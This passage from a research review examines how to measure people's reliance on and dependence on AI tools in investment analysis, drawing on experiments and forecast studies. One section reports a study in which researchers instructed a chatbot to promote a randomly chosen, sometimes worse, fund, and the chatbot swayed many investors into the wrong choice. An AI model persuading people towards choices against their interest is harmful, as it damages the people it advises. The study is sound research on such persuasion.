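Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They picked the reviews so that the AI was right half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict accepted 29.6% of its correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and rejected 71.9% of its wrong advice when their first answer was right. The second figure is weak evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues concluded, because someone who never looked at the tool would reject all of its wrong advice. Participants accepted 28.1% of the wrong advice, nearly the same share as of the correct advice, so they were barely distinguishing between the two. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants accepted 38.9% of its correct advice and 30.6% of its wrong advice, which suggests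 a modest improvement.

The same check is useful for studies that report a single score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations did not affect how often people followed correct advice measurably more than how often they followed incorrect advice. If a tool is usually right, people can score higher just by following it more often.

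The two rates leave out cases where the tool agrees with the analyst's first answer, so they miss false reassurance, in which a tool confirms a wrong answer and the analyst stops checking. A classification by Cabitza and colleagues keeps all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers, but only two of the 22 studies used it. The rates can also depend on very few decisions. If a tool is wrong five times in 100 and the analyst starts out right in four of those cases, each of the four decisions moves her rejection rate by 25 percentage points. Finally, the rates count a sensible decision as a failure when it turns out badly by chance.

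### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Dana accepts every piece of wrong advice, but she gets more answers right than Ruth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, explain how this can happen. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. They separate two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases.

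To see how this works, suppose that 20 of the 30 disagreements concern ordinary companies and the tool is right about 18 of them. The other 10 concern companies that are restructuring their debt, and the tool is right about only two. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the baseline, which is the better score from always following the tool or never following it. Here it is 20, from always following.
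2. Find the benchmark, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is in each kind of case. She would follow the tool on ordinary companies and her own judgement on the rest, and get 18 + 8 = 26 right.
3. Find the best score that a person could reach at her own reliance level. The shortfall from the benchmark is her reliance loss.
4. Compare that best score with what she achieved. The difference is her discrimination loss.

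Ruth follows the tool in 20 of the 30 disagreements, exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker. She could have scored 26 while following it that often, so she has no reliance loss. All eight of her lost answers come from following the tool in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss. Dana always follows the tool, so she can only score 20, and her six lost answers are all reliance loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is six here, so Ruth's discrimination loss is 1.33 and Dana's reliance loss is 1.

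Ruth needs to learn where the tool fails, and telling her to trust it less would not fix her problem. Dana should follow the tool less often, but only if she can learn to spot the restructuring cases. Until then, her best policy is to always follow it, even though a count of the wrong advice she accepts would rank her worst.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments with this method. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations of the AI's advice had not helped because they made people over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that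 even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also consulting the participants. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether people and AI work well together.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no. For investment research, this favours asking an analyst for the probability of a default over asking for a yes or no answer.

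The framework can also score decisions in money, so that a mistake costing $10 counts for less than one costing $10,000. Its weak point is the benchmark, the score an ideal decision-maker would get. When every case is different, working out the ideal choices from the same results used to score people gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit for the benchmark in this way and a lower limit from groups of similar cases. A portfolio manager who makes 40 decisions a year provides few similar cases to group.

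### Questionnaires

Questionnaires cost less than experiments, and a firm can give one to all its staff, but they measure several different things. McGrath and colleagues cut a 12-item trust scale to three items on how people regard a particular system. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of measures of AI skill and use, reports that scores on the short scale changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and that they predicted people's intention to rely on it. A high score is not a sign of over-reliance, since the system may be trustworthy.

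Hou and colleagues built a scale of reliance behaviour that people fill in after solving a problem with generative AI. It sorts their use into four types: reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative. They developed it on 800 responses and checked it on 730 more, then on 1,173 from a second problem-solving activity. The questions are about a task the person has just finished, so the answers depend less on memory than answers about habits do.

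Two other scales are intended to measure dependence itself. Goh's master's thesis, *Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (2025), introduced the Generative AI Dependency Scale, and a later paper with the same title reports six studies of 1,333 participants from the United States and Singapore. The scale covers preoccupation with AI, its negative consequences, and withdrawal (how a person feels without it). Verí reports that people who took the questionnaire twice got similar scores (a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). In Goh's studies, people with higher scores also performed worse on tasks and showed less critical thinking, but this does not establish that dependency caused either.

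The AI Dependence Scale, or AIDep-22, has 22 items on emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, tested it on two groups of 400 students at one university in southwest China. One item is "I can no longer manage complex academic tasks without the assistance of AI." Scores rose with how often students used AI (a correlation of 0.37) and how many different things they used it for (0.48), but hardly at all with time spent using it (0.12). Wu and colleagues call an average of 3.5 or more out of 5 "high dependence", but they did not set that threshold by testing how students performed without AI.

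None of these validation samples consists of investment professionals. Researchers could easily reword an item about academic tasks to mention earnings forecasts, but they would then have to show that the new version predicts how analysts behave. The larger problem is that both dependence scales draw on addiction research. An analyst who feels no distress when her model is offline, and never thinks about it in the evening, could score low even if her forecasts are much less accurate without it.

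Evidence from software professionals suggests that this is a real risk. For *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 of them. Most described what the researchers call functional dependence, meaning the tool had become part of their routine because it made them productive. Few described anything like addiction. The survey explored people's experiences and was not designed to estimate how common each pattern is.

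People's reports of their own reliance are also imperfect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Self-ratings of skill seem even less accurate. Verí pooled three studies and found a correlation of 0.055, indistinguishable from zero, between people's ratings of their own AI knowledge and their test scores. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

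A questionnaire can be more informative if its designers test it against behaviour. Lau and colleagues tested a 13-item scale of critical thinking during AI use this way. People with higher scores judged the truth of claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. An equivalent scale for investment would have to predict which analysts catch a wrong figure in an AI summary.

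### Records of use

The simplest measures of reliance that software can log are the acceptance rate, or how often an analyst publishes the tool's output unchanged, and the override rate, or how often she changes it. A firm can collect both for years at little cost and without questioning analysts, which makes them well suited to studying tool tenure. But acceptance alone doesn't show reliance, because the analyst may have reached the same figure herself.

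Records of overrides are more useful when they include outcomes. Suppose an analyst overrides 20 of a tool's 100 forecasts, and her overrides reduce the average error on those 20 from 25 cents to 18. If she overrides only five forecasts the following year, the tool may have improved or she may have stopped checking its forecasts. If the tool's errors on the forecasts she accepts have grown, she is probably missing mistakes she used to catch.

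The time an analyst spends checking an automated summary is an imperfect measure of how much she relies on it. Approving a 30-page summary four seconds after it appears is strong evidence that she did not read it, but a ten-minute gap could mean that she checked it carefully or that she left her desk. A record of whether she opened the original filing is better evidence, although it does not show whether she understood what she read. Firm records also omit her use of any chat assistant on her own phone.

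The Offloading Score estimates the share of a task's mental effort that a person hands over to AI. It does this by reconstructing how the person would have done the task without AI, according to *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use. In a simplified version, if writing a research note takes ten equally demanding steps and the analyst does four herself and leaves the other six to AI, her score is 0.6.

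Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) validated the measure in *Offloading Score* with 40 software developers and checked it only against time pressure. They acknowledge that their method may misidentify steps and that it compares everyone with a general user. The second limitation matters in investment, where a veteran may skip steps that a junior analyst needs. A high score also doesn't prove harm, because the steps an analyst hands over might all be copying and formatting.

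Trading records are less direct evidence of reliance. *Strategic Complexity and Behavioral Distortion* (2025) proposes an index of how private investors' behaviour shifts once they have language models. It combines changes in trading frequency, portfolio concentration, exposure to volatility and the use of options trades with several parts. The proposal includes no data. All four measures can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as can the holdings from which researchers infer fund managers' reliance.

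### Withdrawal tests

The most direct way to measure dependency is a withdrawal test, which compares people's performance with a tool to their performance after it is removed. If they do worse without the tool, they depend on it.

To measure lost skill, researchers need people's unaided scores from before and after they used the tool, and a comparison group that never had it. Suppose a firm randomly gives half its analysts a forecasting tool for a year. At the start, both groups make 70 acceptable forecasts in 100. At the end, the analysts with the tool make 85, but only 64 when the firm switches it off. The comparison group, after another year of practice, makes 72.

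Without the tool, the users' output falls from 85 forecasts in 100 to 64, and this drop of 21 measures their dependency. Analysts in the comparison group, who practised without the tool, reach 72. Thirteen of the 21 forecasts are therefore help that the tool gives beyond what practised analysts can do alone. The other eight reflect the users' weaker ability, since they lost six and missed out on two that they would have gained from practice. The firm would not detect those two missed gains without the comparison group.

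Chance can easily hide a difference of this size. To separate 72% from 64% by two standard errors, the firm would need about 270 independent forecasts from each group. Forecasts for companies in the same industry and quarter tend to go wrong together, so in practice it would need more than that.

The timing of the test also affects the result. On the first morning without a tool, an analyst may struggle because her spreadsheets no longer update. After a month, she may have relearned what she had forgotten. Testing at both points separates temporary disruption from lasting loss of skill. Accidental outages give weaker evidence than planned removals, because systems may fail on the busiest days, when forecasts would have been worse anyway. Planned removals are rare where clients' money is at stake, but a firm can use practice cases instead. Alam cites randomised experiments outside finance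 in which people worked with an AI and then without it.

Researchers can run reliance drills, in which they plant errors in a tool's output and count how many people catch them. This tests how people respond when a tool is wrong, which removing the tool does not. An analyst who knows that her model is offline will do the work herself, but she may not notice when a working model gives her a bad figure.

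Firms that cannot remove a tool could track the accuracy of the estimates analysts make before seeing its advice. If those estimates get worse while a comparison group's do not, the analysts may be losing skill, or they may be trying less hard because they know they will see the tool's advice.

### What each measure can answer

The measures differ in how well they answer the three questions about greater use, excessive use and lost ability.

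| Measure | Is she using the tool more? | Is her use excessive? | Has her unaided ability fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | Yes, for numerical advice | Only by comparison with a best weight | No, but her first estimates give a clue |
| Agreement and switch fractions | Yes | No | No |
| Schemmer and colleagues' two rates | Partly | Yes, where the right answer is known | No, but her first answers give a clue |
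| Guo and colleagues' framework | Yes, through the reliance level | Yes, and separately from poor choice of cases | No |
| Short trust scale | No, it measures an attitude | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues' reliance-behaviour scale | Partly, by her own account | Thoughtless use is a warning sign | No |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale and AIDep-22 | Weakly | Only by her own account | Only by her own account |
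| Acceptance, overrides and checking time | Yes | Only with outcomes added | No |
| Offloading Score | Yes, as a share of effort | No | No |
| Withdrawal test | No | No | Yes, with an earlier unaided score and a comparison group |

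## Experiments on taking financial advice from algorithms

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives an algorithm's advice so they can measure how much it changes people's decisions. Experiments in finance seem to contradict each other. In some experiments, people avoid algorithms that would help them, while in others they overpay for algorithms or make poor choices by following them. Most participants were students, online volunteers or bank customers, so the results may not hold for investment professionals.

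### Paying for stock forecasts

In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) predicted that people would pay more for experts' forecasts than for an algorithm's. They based this on a 2009 experiment by Önkal and colleagues, in which people forecasting share prices relied less on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a human.

Researchers recruited 311 students at the University of Osaka for 90-minute sessions. Each student saw a year of prices for ten unnamed American shares and forecast each price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points, minus one point for each percentage point of error. The students then stated the most they would pay for advice, from 0 to 10 points, and forecast the same ten prices again. For each forecast, a computer drew a random price for the advice. Anyone who had offered at least that much received the advice and paid the drawn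 price instead of their own offer, so nobody could gain by understating what the advice was worth to them.

One group of participants could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm. A second could buy the average forecast of 198 certified Japanese analysts, and a third the average forecast of 233 earlier students. The participants did not know how accurate the advice was.

| Source of advice | Average offer (points) | Weight of advice | Change in score with advice (points) | Change after paying for it (points) |
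|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | +0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | +0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 0.57 | +1.21 | −1.43 |

The students offered to pay the most for the algorithm's advice, although the difference between those offers and their offers for the analysts' advice could be due to chance. They moved their own forecasts about 80% of the way toward the algorithm's, but their scores barely improved. When they forecast again without the algorithm's advice, their scores rose by 0.50 points, so on average the advice was not worth paying for.

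The earlier students' average probably did well because averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors. The certified analysts had little chance to do better, since they were trained to value companies and saw only a chart with no name on it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about analysts' skill at their real work, and none about how they treat advice, because they only gave it.

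Participants might have overpaid because they had too little feedback. In February 2026, Hanaki and colleagues ran a second experiment with 201 people and 20 rounds. After every round, participants learned how accurate the advice had been and how much they would have gained by following it, even if they had not bought it. Their offers fell by only about 0.04 points a round, and they kept overpaying, especially for the algorithm. They raised their offers for the algorithm after it had improved their forecasts, without properly weighing the improvement against the price.

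This time, participants valued the algorithm and the experts about equally but followed the experts more closely. The weight of advice was about 0.74 for the experts and 0.60 for the algorithm. A researcher who looked only at payments would have missed some aversion to algorithms that appeared in the final forecasts.

### Choosing who manages the money

Investors can also hand over the whole decision. Hanaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Germann and Merkle with 114 students in Germany, which found no strong preference between human fund managers and algorithms. In each session, the student with the best score on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others chose ten times whether to invest with that student or with an algorithm. The student and the algorithm then each chose repeatedly between a bond that paid €3 and a share that paid either €5 or €1.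 Each investor received the proceeds of one randomly drawn round, minus fees.

When the fees were equal, 56% of investors chose the algorithm at first. The share fell to 44% around the middle of the session, then rose to 63% by the end as the algorithm's lead of about 58 cents a round became clearer. Fees mattered much more. When one manager cost a euro more than the other, over 80% of investors chose the cheaper one.

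Even the best strategy often picked the asset that then paid less, so investors saw the algorithm make many mistakes. They did not react measurably more harshly to these than to the mistakes of the student who played the fund manager. But they responded more to lucky results than to good decisions, the error that makes investment tools so hard to judge in practice. Because the fund manager was a student, the experiment concerns clients' choices, not how professionals use algorithms.

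Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, recruited finance professionals for an online experiment in which they competed with an algorithm for clients. Members of the public acted as the clients and chose who would invest for them. They preferred algorithms, followed by professionals whose pay rose with the client's results, and then professionals on a fixed payment. Clients were more likely to delegate if they trusted the algorithm or the professional, or if they tended to shift blame onto others. Those who made better decisions themselves delegated less. The experiment measured demand for algorithms, but not whether professionals who use them rely on them too much.

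### A chatbot that promotes the wrong fund

Share prices are so noisy that good and bad advice can look alike. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by designing a choice that has a right answer. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two fictional funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. An investor who puts in x units each period ends up with an amount proportional to:

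Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97

Fund A is better at 50 units (43.7 against 42.7), and Fund B is better at 100 units (91.2 against 89.2). The two are equal at about 66.7 units. The index multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so its movements never change which fund is better.

The researchers, at the University of Bayreuth, ran the experiment online with a final sample of 3,700 people, 2,300 of them investors. Participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed £2.50, and investors who chose the better fund earned more. Of the investors who decided alone, 64% chose the better fund. Others first exchanged messages with a human adviser or with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed the chatbot to promote a fund they had chosen at random. They assigned each human adviser a fund and paid the adviser a commission if the investor picked it.

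| Adviser | Investors who chose correctly when the adviser promoted the better fund | Investors who chose correctly when the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Member of the public | 80% | 49% |
| Self-declared financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 36% of investors chose the worse fund. Good advice from the chatbot prevented about two thirds of those mistakes, while bad advice led investors to choose the worse fund in nearly half of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen the better one. Investors therefore resisted bad advice somewhat more often than good advice. Learning that a bank might profit from their choice did not make them measurably more careful.

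People who invested at least 67 units chose correctly 88% of the time on their own, but only 48% of the time when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. According to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), this suggests that AI can talk financially capable people out of choices they would otherwise get right. These investors scored higher on financial literacy, but the 88% may overstate their ability. As Greubel and colleagues point out, people may just pick the fund with the lower management fee, which is the right choice for large sums and the wrong one for small sums. People who invested less chose correctly only 28% of the time on their own, which is worse than chance and fits this explanation.

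The 200 self-declared financial advisers gave advice but did not receive any, so the experiment measures how persuasive they were and leaves open whether the same chatbot would have persuaded them. They were almost as influential as the chatbot, although the sample is too small to measure the gap precisely. Instructing the chatbot to promote the worse fund is also a harsher test than an ordinary mistake, because the chatbot then argues for the wrong answer.

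### Bankers with the final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave an algorithm's output to working professionals at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a model on more than a million past loans, using seven facts about each loan to predict whether the borrower would default. The model's predictions were right 73% of the time.

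In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans. They rated the risk on a seven-level scale and recommended whether a typical customer should invest. They then saw a model's risk rating and did both again. The researchers picked one of each banker's recommendations from before the model's rating and one from after it, and paid the banker €10 for each that proved correct.

The bankers moved towards the model after seeing its risk ratings. Their final recommendations matched the model's in 70% of the 270 cases. The bankers saw only the model's risk rating, not its recommendation, so the other 30% were not strictly overrides. A banker could accept the rating and still disagree with the model about whether the interest made the loan worthwhile.

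When the bankers had the final say, their recommendations were right about 3 percentage points less often than the model's, a gap that chance could explain. With so few bankers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points worse to 2 points better, so they may have made the advice modestly worse, although Yang and colleagues conclude that their involvement did no harm. Firms usually give a person the final say in the hope of improving on the model, and there is no sign that the bankers did.

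The researchers then tested the advice on 130 of the bank's customers, who decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, before and again after receiving advice. At least one customer in ten would receive the outcome of one decision in real money. Some customers learned that their advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. The second group followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often. The two groups received different advice on some loans, but on the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% of the time without one.

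To test whether customers expected a banker and an AI together to be more accurate than an AI alone, the researchers gave a third group the bankers' advice without mentioning the AI. These customers followed it about as often as those who knew about both, so a belief that the combination was more accurate does not seem to explain their choices. The banker's involvement mattered most for the riskier loans, where customers had more reason to want reassurance. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave 100 people online identical advice and told them all that it was right about 70% of the time. The results suggested that the banker's involvement mattered because of emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser, rather than a belief that the banker improved the predictions.

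Customers gained from following the advice more closely because it was right for seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the model were unreliable. An investment firm that puts an adviser's name on a model's recommendation may therefore increase clients' reliance on the model even if the adviser has not made it more accurate.

### Cognitive surrender

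Gregory Bond of Man Group used the phrase "cognitive surrender" for employees' overdependence on AI. Shaw and Nave (2026) define it more narrowly in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person still directs the reasoning.

In three experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to general reasoning puzzles, not investment decisions. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, many people answer that the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. Participants could consult a chat assistant as often as they liked. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the assistant to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short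 explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, and those with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of them. When they consulted it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These solve rates include puzzles on which people with access did not consult it.

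The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the assistant did, because people who worked alone also got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted the assistant were about as good at the puzzles as everyone else, its wrong answers raised their error rate from 54% to 80% and so caused about a third of their errors.

Access to the assistant also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence at 77.0, compared with 65.3 for people without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not measurably less confident. This could be costly in investing, because a portfolio manager who is more confident in a mistaken view may put more money behind it.

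In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the assistant, they got 33% right, compared with 47% for people without a time limit. But they did not consult the assistant more often or follow its wrong answers more often. This result does not support the idea that time pressure alone pushes people towards AI, although 30 seconds may be too short to type a question and read the reply. Only the third experiment paid people for each correct answer and told them whether they had been right. In that experiment, the rate at which people rejected wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

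It is less clear whether participants stopped thinking, as the word "surrender" implies. The main measures record which answers participants gave, and some participants may have checked the assistant's explanation and found it convincing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. It likewise leaves to future work any direct measure of whether people check the advice. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a tool that is usually right.

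The same doubt applies to Shaw and Nave's study, in which the assistant was wrong about half the time. They accept that surrender can be the best policy when the system is better than the person. They also found that people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who did better on a short intelligence test followed them less often. They did not test whether professional expertise also makes people less likely to follow wrong answers.

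### Why some people avoid algorithms and others overuse them

Whether people rely on an algorithm depends partly on whether they can see its mistakes. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people turned away from algorithms after learning that the algorithms were imperfect, even when they outperformed humans. The Bayreuth investors chose a fund before they could find out whether the chatbot had misled them, so they had no mistake to react to. The Osaka students did see errors, but almost every share forecast is off by some amount, so poor advice did not stand out. An analyst may likewise stop using a good summarising tool after it gives one obviously wrong revenue figure, yet keep following a weak stock-picking model for years.

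Price also affects people's choices and can hide their attitudes. A preference that disappears when the fee changes by a euro is weak, but if Germann and Merkle had tested only unequal fees, they would have seen a strong preference for one manager or the other. Analysts usually pay nothing for the tools their firms provide, so the experiments on price are more informative about firms deciding whether to buy a tool than about analysts who already have one.

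The results also depend on the task and on what the algorithm is compared with. People tend to accept algorithms more readily for tasks that seem objective, according to research that Yang and colleagues cite, so an analyst might accept a model's estimate of default risk but reject its assessment of a chief executive's character. Choosing an algorithm over another person is also different from choosing it over one's own judgement. An overconfident person might choose an algorithm over a fund manager but still ignore its advice when it contradicts her own view.

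Accountability can either increase or reduce reliance on algorithms. Clients who like to shift blame delegate more, while doctors and other specialists may resist an AI that threatens their authority. In these experiments, the people who received an algorithm's advice did not have to defend their decisions to an investment committee, their losses were small, and their careers did not depend on the outcome.

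Professionals may behave differently from students. Hanaki and colleagues cite research by Logg and colleagues in which experienced professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. This fits the theory of technology dominance, which predicts that reliance falls as people gain experience of a task. But Yang and colleagues cite evidence that recruiters did worse when they trusted a high-performing AI too much. In the experiments described here, the only finance professionals who received an algorithm's output were the 27 bankers, who each spent about ten minutes on the task. This sample is far too small to settle whether investment professionals are more prone to algorithm aversion or to over-reliance.

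### What an hour cannot show about dependency

In several of these experiments, people who used a misleading tool made worse decisions than people who had no tool. This shows that a tool can do harm the first time someone uses it, but not that using it made anyone dependent, because the participants had not used it long enough to lose a skill.

In the second puzzle experiment, each participant faced one puzzle without the assistant, at a random point in the session. Those without a time limit solved it 46.9% of the time, compared with 45.8% for people in the first experiment who never had the assistant. Using the assistant for the other puzzles had not visibly weakened participants' reasoning. But the session was too short for a skill to fade, so the result doesn't show what would happen after a year. Other researchers have tested people's unaided skill after longer use.

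A short session is also a poor guide to whether reliance grows. In Germann and Merkle's experiment, the share of investors who chose the algorithm fell and then rose within about 40 minutes. In the second Osaka experiment, people who had received the algorithm's advice more times gave it less weight. Both groups were still learning what the algorithm could do, whereas an analyst who has used a model for three years has mostly finished learning this. Her reliance may depend more on habit, on how well she remembers the work she has handed over, and on whether she could still do it herself.

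The participants also had no reason to protect their forecasting skill. A student who will never forecast another share price can copy an algorithm completely without losing a skill they will need, unlike an analyst who has to forecast every quarter.

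## Analysts' reports and forecasts after AI tools arrive

Securities analysts make forecasts as part of their jobs, so researchers can compare years of forecasts with companies' later results, which an hour-long experiment doesn't allow. But firms don't give out tools at random, and a published report contains only the analyst's final forecast, not the one she would have made without the tool. Findings from studies of these forecasts differ on whether AI makes them better or worse.

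### The launch of FactSet's Mercury

In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied what happened after FactSet, which sells financial data and software, launched an AI tool called Mercury in December 2023. An analyst can ask Mercury in plain English which companies have rising debt and get an answer with a chart. Mercury can also assemble charts and tables into a presentation. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra for it, and FactSet's main competitors took about another year to offer a tool as closely tied to their own data.

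The researchers collected 162,862 reports on US companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept those that contained a new earnings forecast and came from teams that published both before and after the launch. This left 46,853 report-firm pairs, in which a report on three companies counts three times. The reports came from 413 teams at 21 brokerages, but JPMorgan and Wells Fargo published about 60% of them.

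Xue and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how reports citing FactSet changed after Mercury's launch, then subtracted the change in other reports over the same period. If reports citing FactSet gained five sources and other reports gained one, the estimated effect would be four sources. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all analysts equally, such as a change in the economy. They also adjusted for the analyst, the company and the brokerage. The design assumes that, without Mercury, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

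A language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the distinct sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two students checked a sample of its work and found errors or omissions in about 3% of sources, 11% of topics and 9% of methods.

### Richer reports and less accurate forecasts

After the launch, the number of sources in reports that cite FactSet rose by 26% relative to other reports, the number of topics by 24% and the number of methods by 21%. The number of sources behind charts rose by 29%, which is consistent with the tool's ability to draw charts. Reports also got longer. When Xue and colleagues compared reports of similar length, most of the gains shrank by about half or more, although they argue that the AI caused part of the extra length. Analysts also worked faster, with the share of reports published within three days of a company's results rising by about 3 percentage points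 from roughly 29%.

Forecasts, however, became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. To measure this, the researchers took the median error of everyone who had forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days, subtracted the analyst's own error, and divided the result by the standard deviation of all the errors. For example, an analyst with an error of 6 cents scores 0.5 if the median error is 10 cents and the standard deviation is 8 cents.

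The score of reports that cite FactSet fell by 0.157 relative to other reports. In this example, that is a little over one cent a share. A new forecast usually beats older ones, and the average score in the sample was 0.435, so the fall is more than a third of the usual lead. Investors also reacted less to these reports, with the extra trading around them falling by 21% of the average.

The first draft of Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) reported much larger effects, including a 59% rise in forecast errors. The September 2026 version replaced that figure with the 0.157 decline. The estimated gains also fell, from 40% to 26% for sources, 34% to 24% for topics and 25% to 21% for methods. Estimates that change this much between drafts depend heavily on how researchers choose and measure the data, which is a reason to treat the new ones as provisional.

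When most forecasts are improving, a group of analysts can also fall behind others without making larger errors than before. *Has Earnings Forecast Accuracy Improved in the AI Era?* (2026), a preprint covering large and small US companies, found that forecasts for both became substantially more accurate from 2023. The end of the pandemic could explain that improvement as easily as AI could.

### The case for limited attention

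Xue and colleagues argue that Mercury gives analysts more material than they have time to check and combine. If so, accuracy should fall most for the busiest analysts. The researchers split the sample three different ways and found this pattern each time.

| How they split the sample | Change in accuracy score, busier analysts | Change in accuracy score, less busy analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Companies followed: more or fewer than the median | −0.174 | +0.044 |
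| Team size: smaller or larger | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Companies whose forecasts changed that day: several or one | −0.205 | −0.066 |

Chance could explain all three figures for the less busy analysts. The differences between the groups are less certain than they look, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. None of the three differences would reach the usual 5% threshold in an ordinary two-sided test.

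The researchers then asked whether a machine would also have done worse with the same information. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict earnings from 66 inputs. The analyst's report supplied 48 of these, including the number of charts that pointed to higher earnings. Another 16 described the company, and the last two were the mean and median of recent forecasts by all analysts. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the data, used it to predict earnings for the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

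The model's typical error was about 14% smaller than the analysts'. In these tests, the accuracy score of analysts whose reports cite FactSet fell by 0.100 after the launch, while the model's score barely changed. The model did not get worse on busy analysts' reports either. This suggests that the reports still contained good information but that the analysts used it less well.

The benchmark has two weaknesses. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned from data later than the years it was predicting, which no analyst could do. The model also received other analysts' forecasts, and if it relied mainly on those, it would have stayed accurate even if the rest of the material had deteriorated. In a separate test, which partly answers the second concern, the positive and negative signals in the reports predicted later changes in earnings about as well as before.

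The evidence on how information overload reduces accuracy is weaker. After the launch, reports that cite FactSet contained more conflicting signals, and reports with more conflicting signals had less accurate forecasts. But the measure of conflict rose by only 0.016, and each unit of it lowers the accuracy score by 0.256, so conflicting signals account for a fall of about 0.004, less than 3% of the 0.157 decline. The measure is crude, however, and may miss much of the conflict that analysts faced.

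### Citing FactSet is not the same as using its AI

Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet, but not whether the analysts had used Mercury. An analyst may cite FactSet for a share-price chart she made without Mercury, or use Mercury to find a figure and cite only the company's accounts. The researchers therefore describe their result as the effect of exposure to FactSet after it added AI.

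The writing showed only weak signs of AI use. After the launch, sentences in reports that cite FactSet became more uniform, and AI-detection software flagged more of a small sample of the reports. Both results were only marginally significant, and a third measure moved in the opposite direction from what would be expected with AI use, by an amount that chance could explain. The reports became richer in the first quarter after the launch, although FactSet's preview programme for its AI products had reached just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year. Those clients could include all 21 brokerages in the sample or only a few of them.

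Some evidence does suggest that Mercury caused the change. Reports that cite FactSet's main competitors (Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ) showed no similar change, so a general improvement in data software is an unlikely explanation. Before the launch, the content of reports that cite FactSet had also followed much the same trend as that of other reports, but this does not establish that the accuracy of their forecasts had done so.

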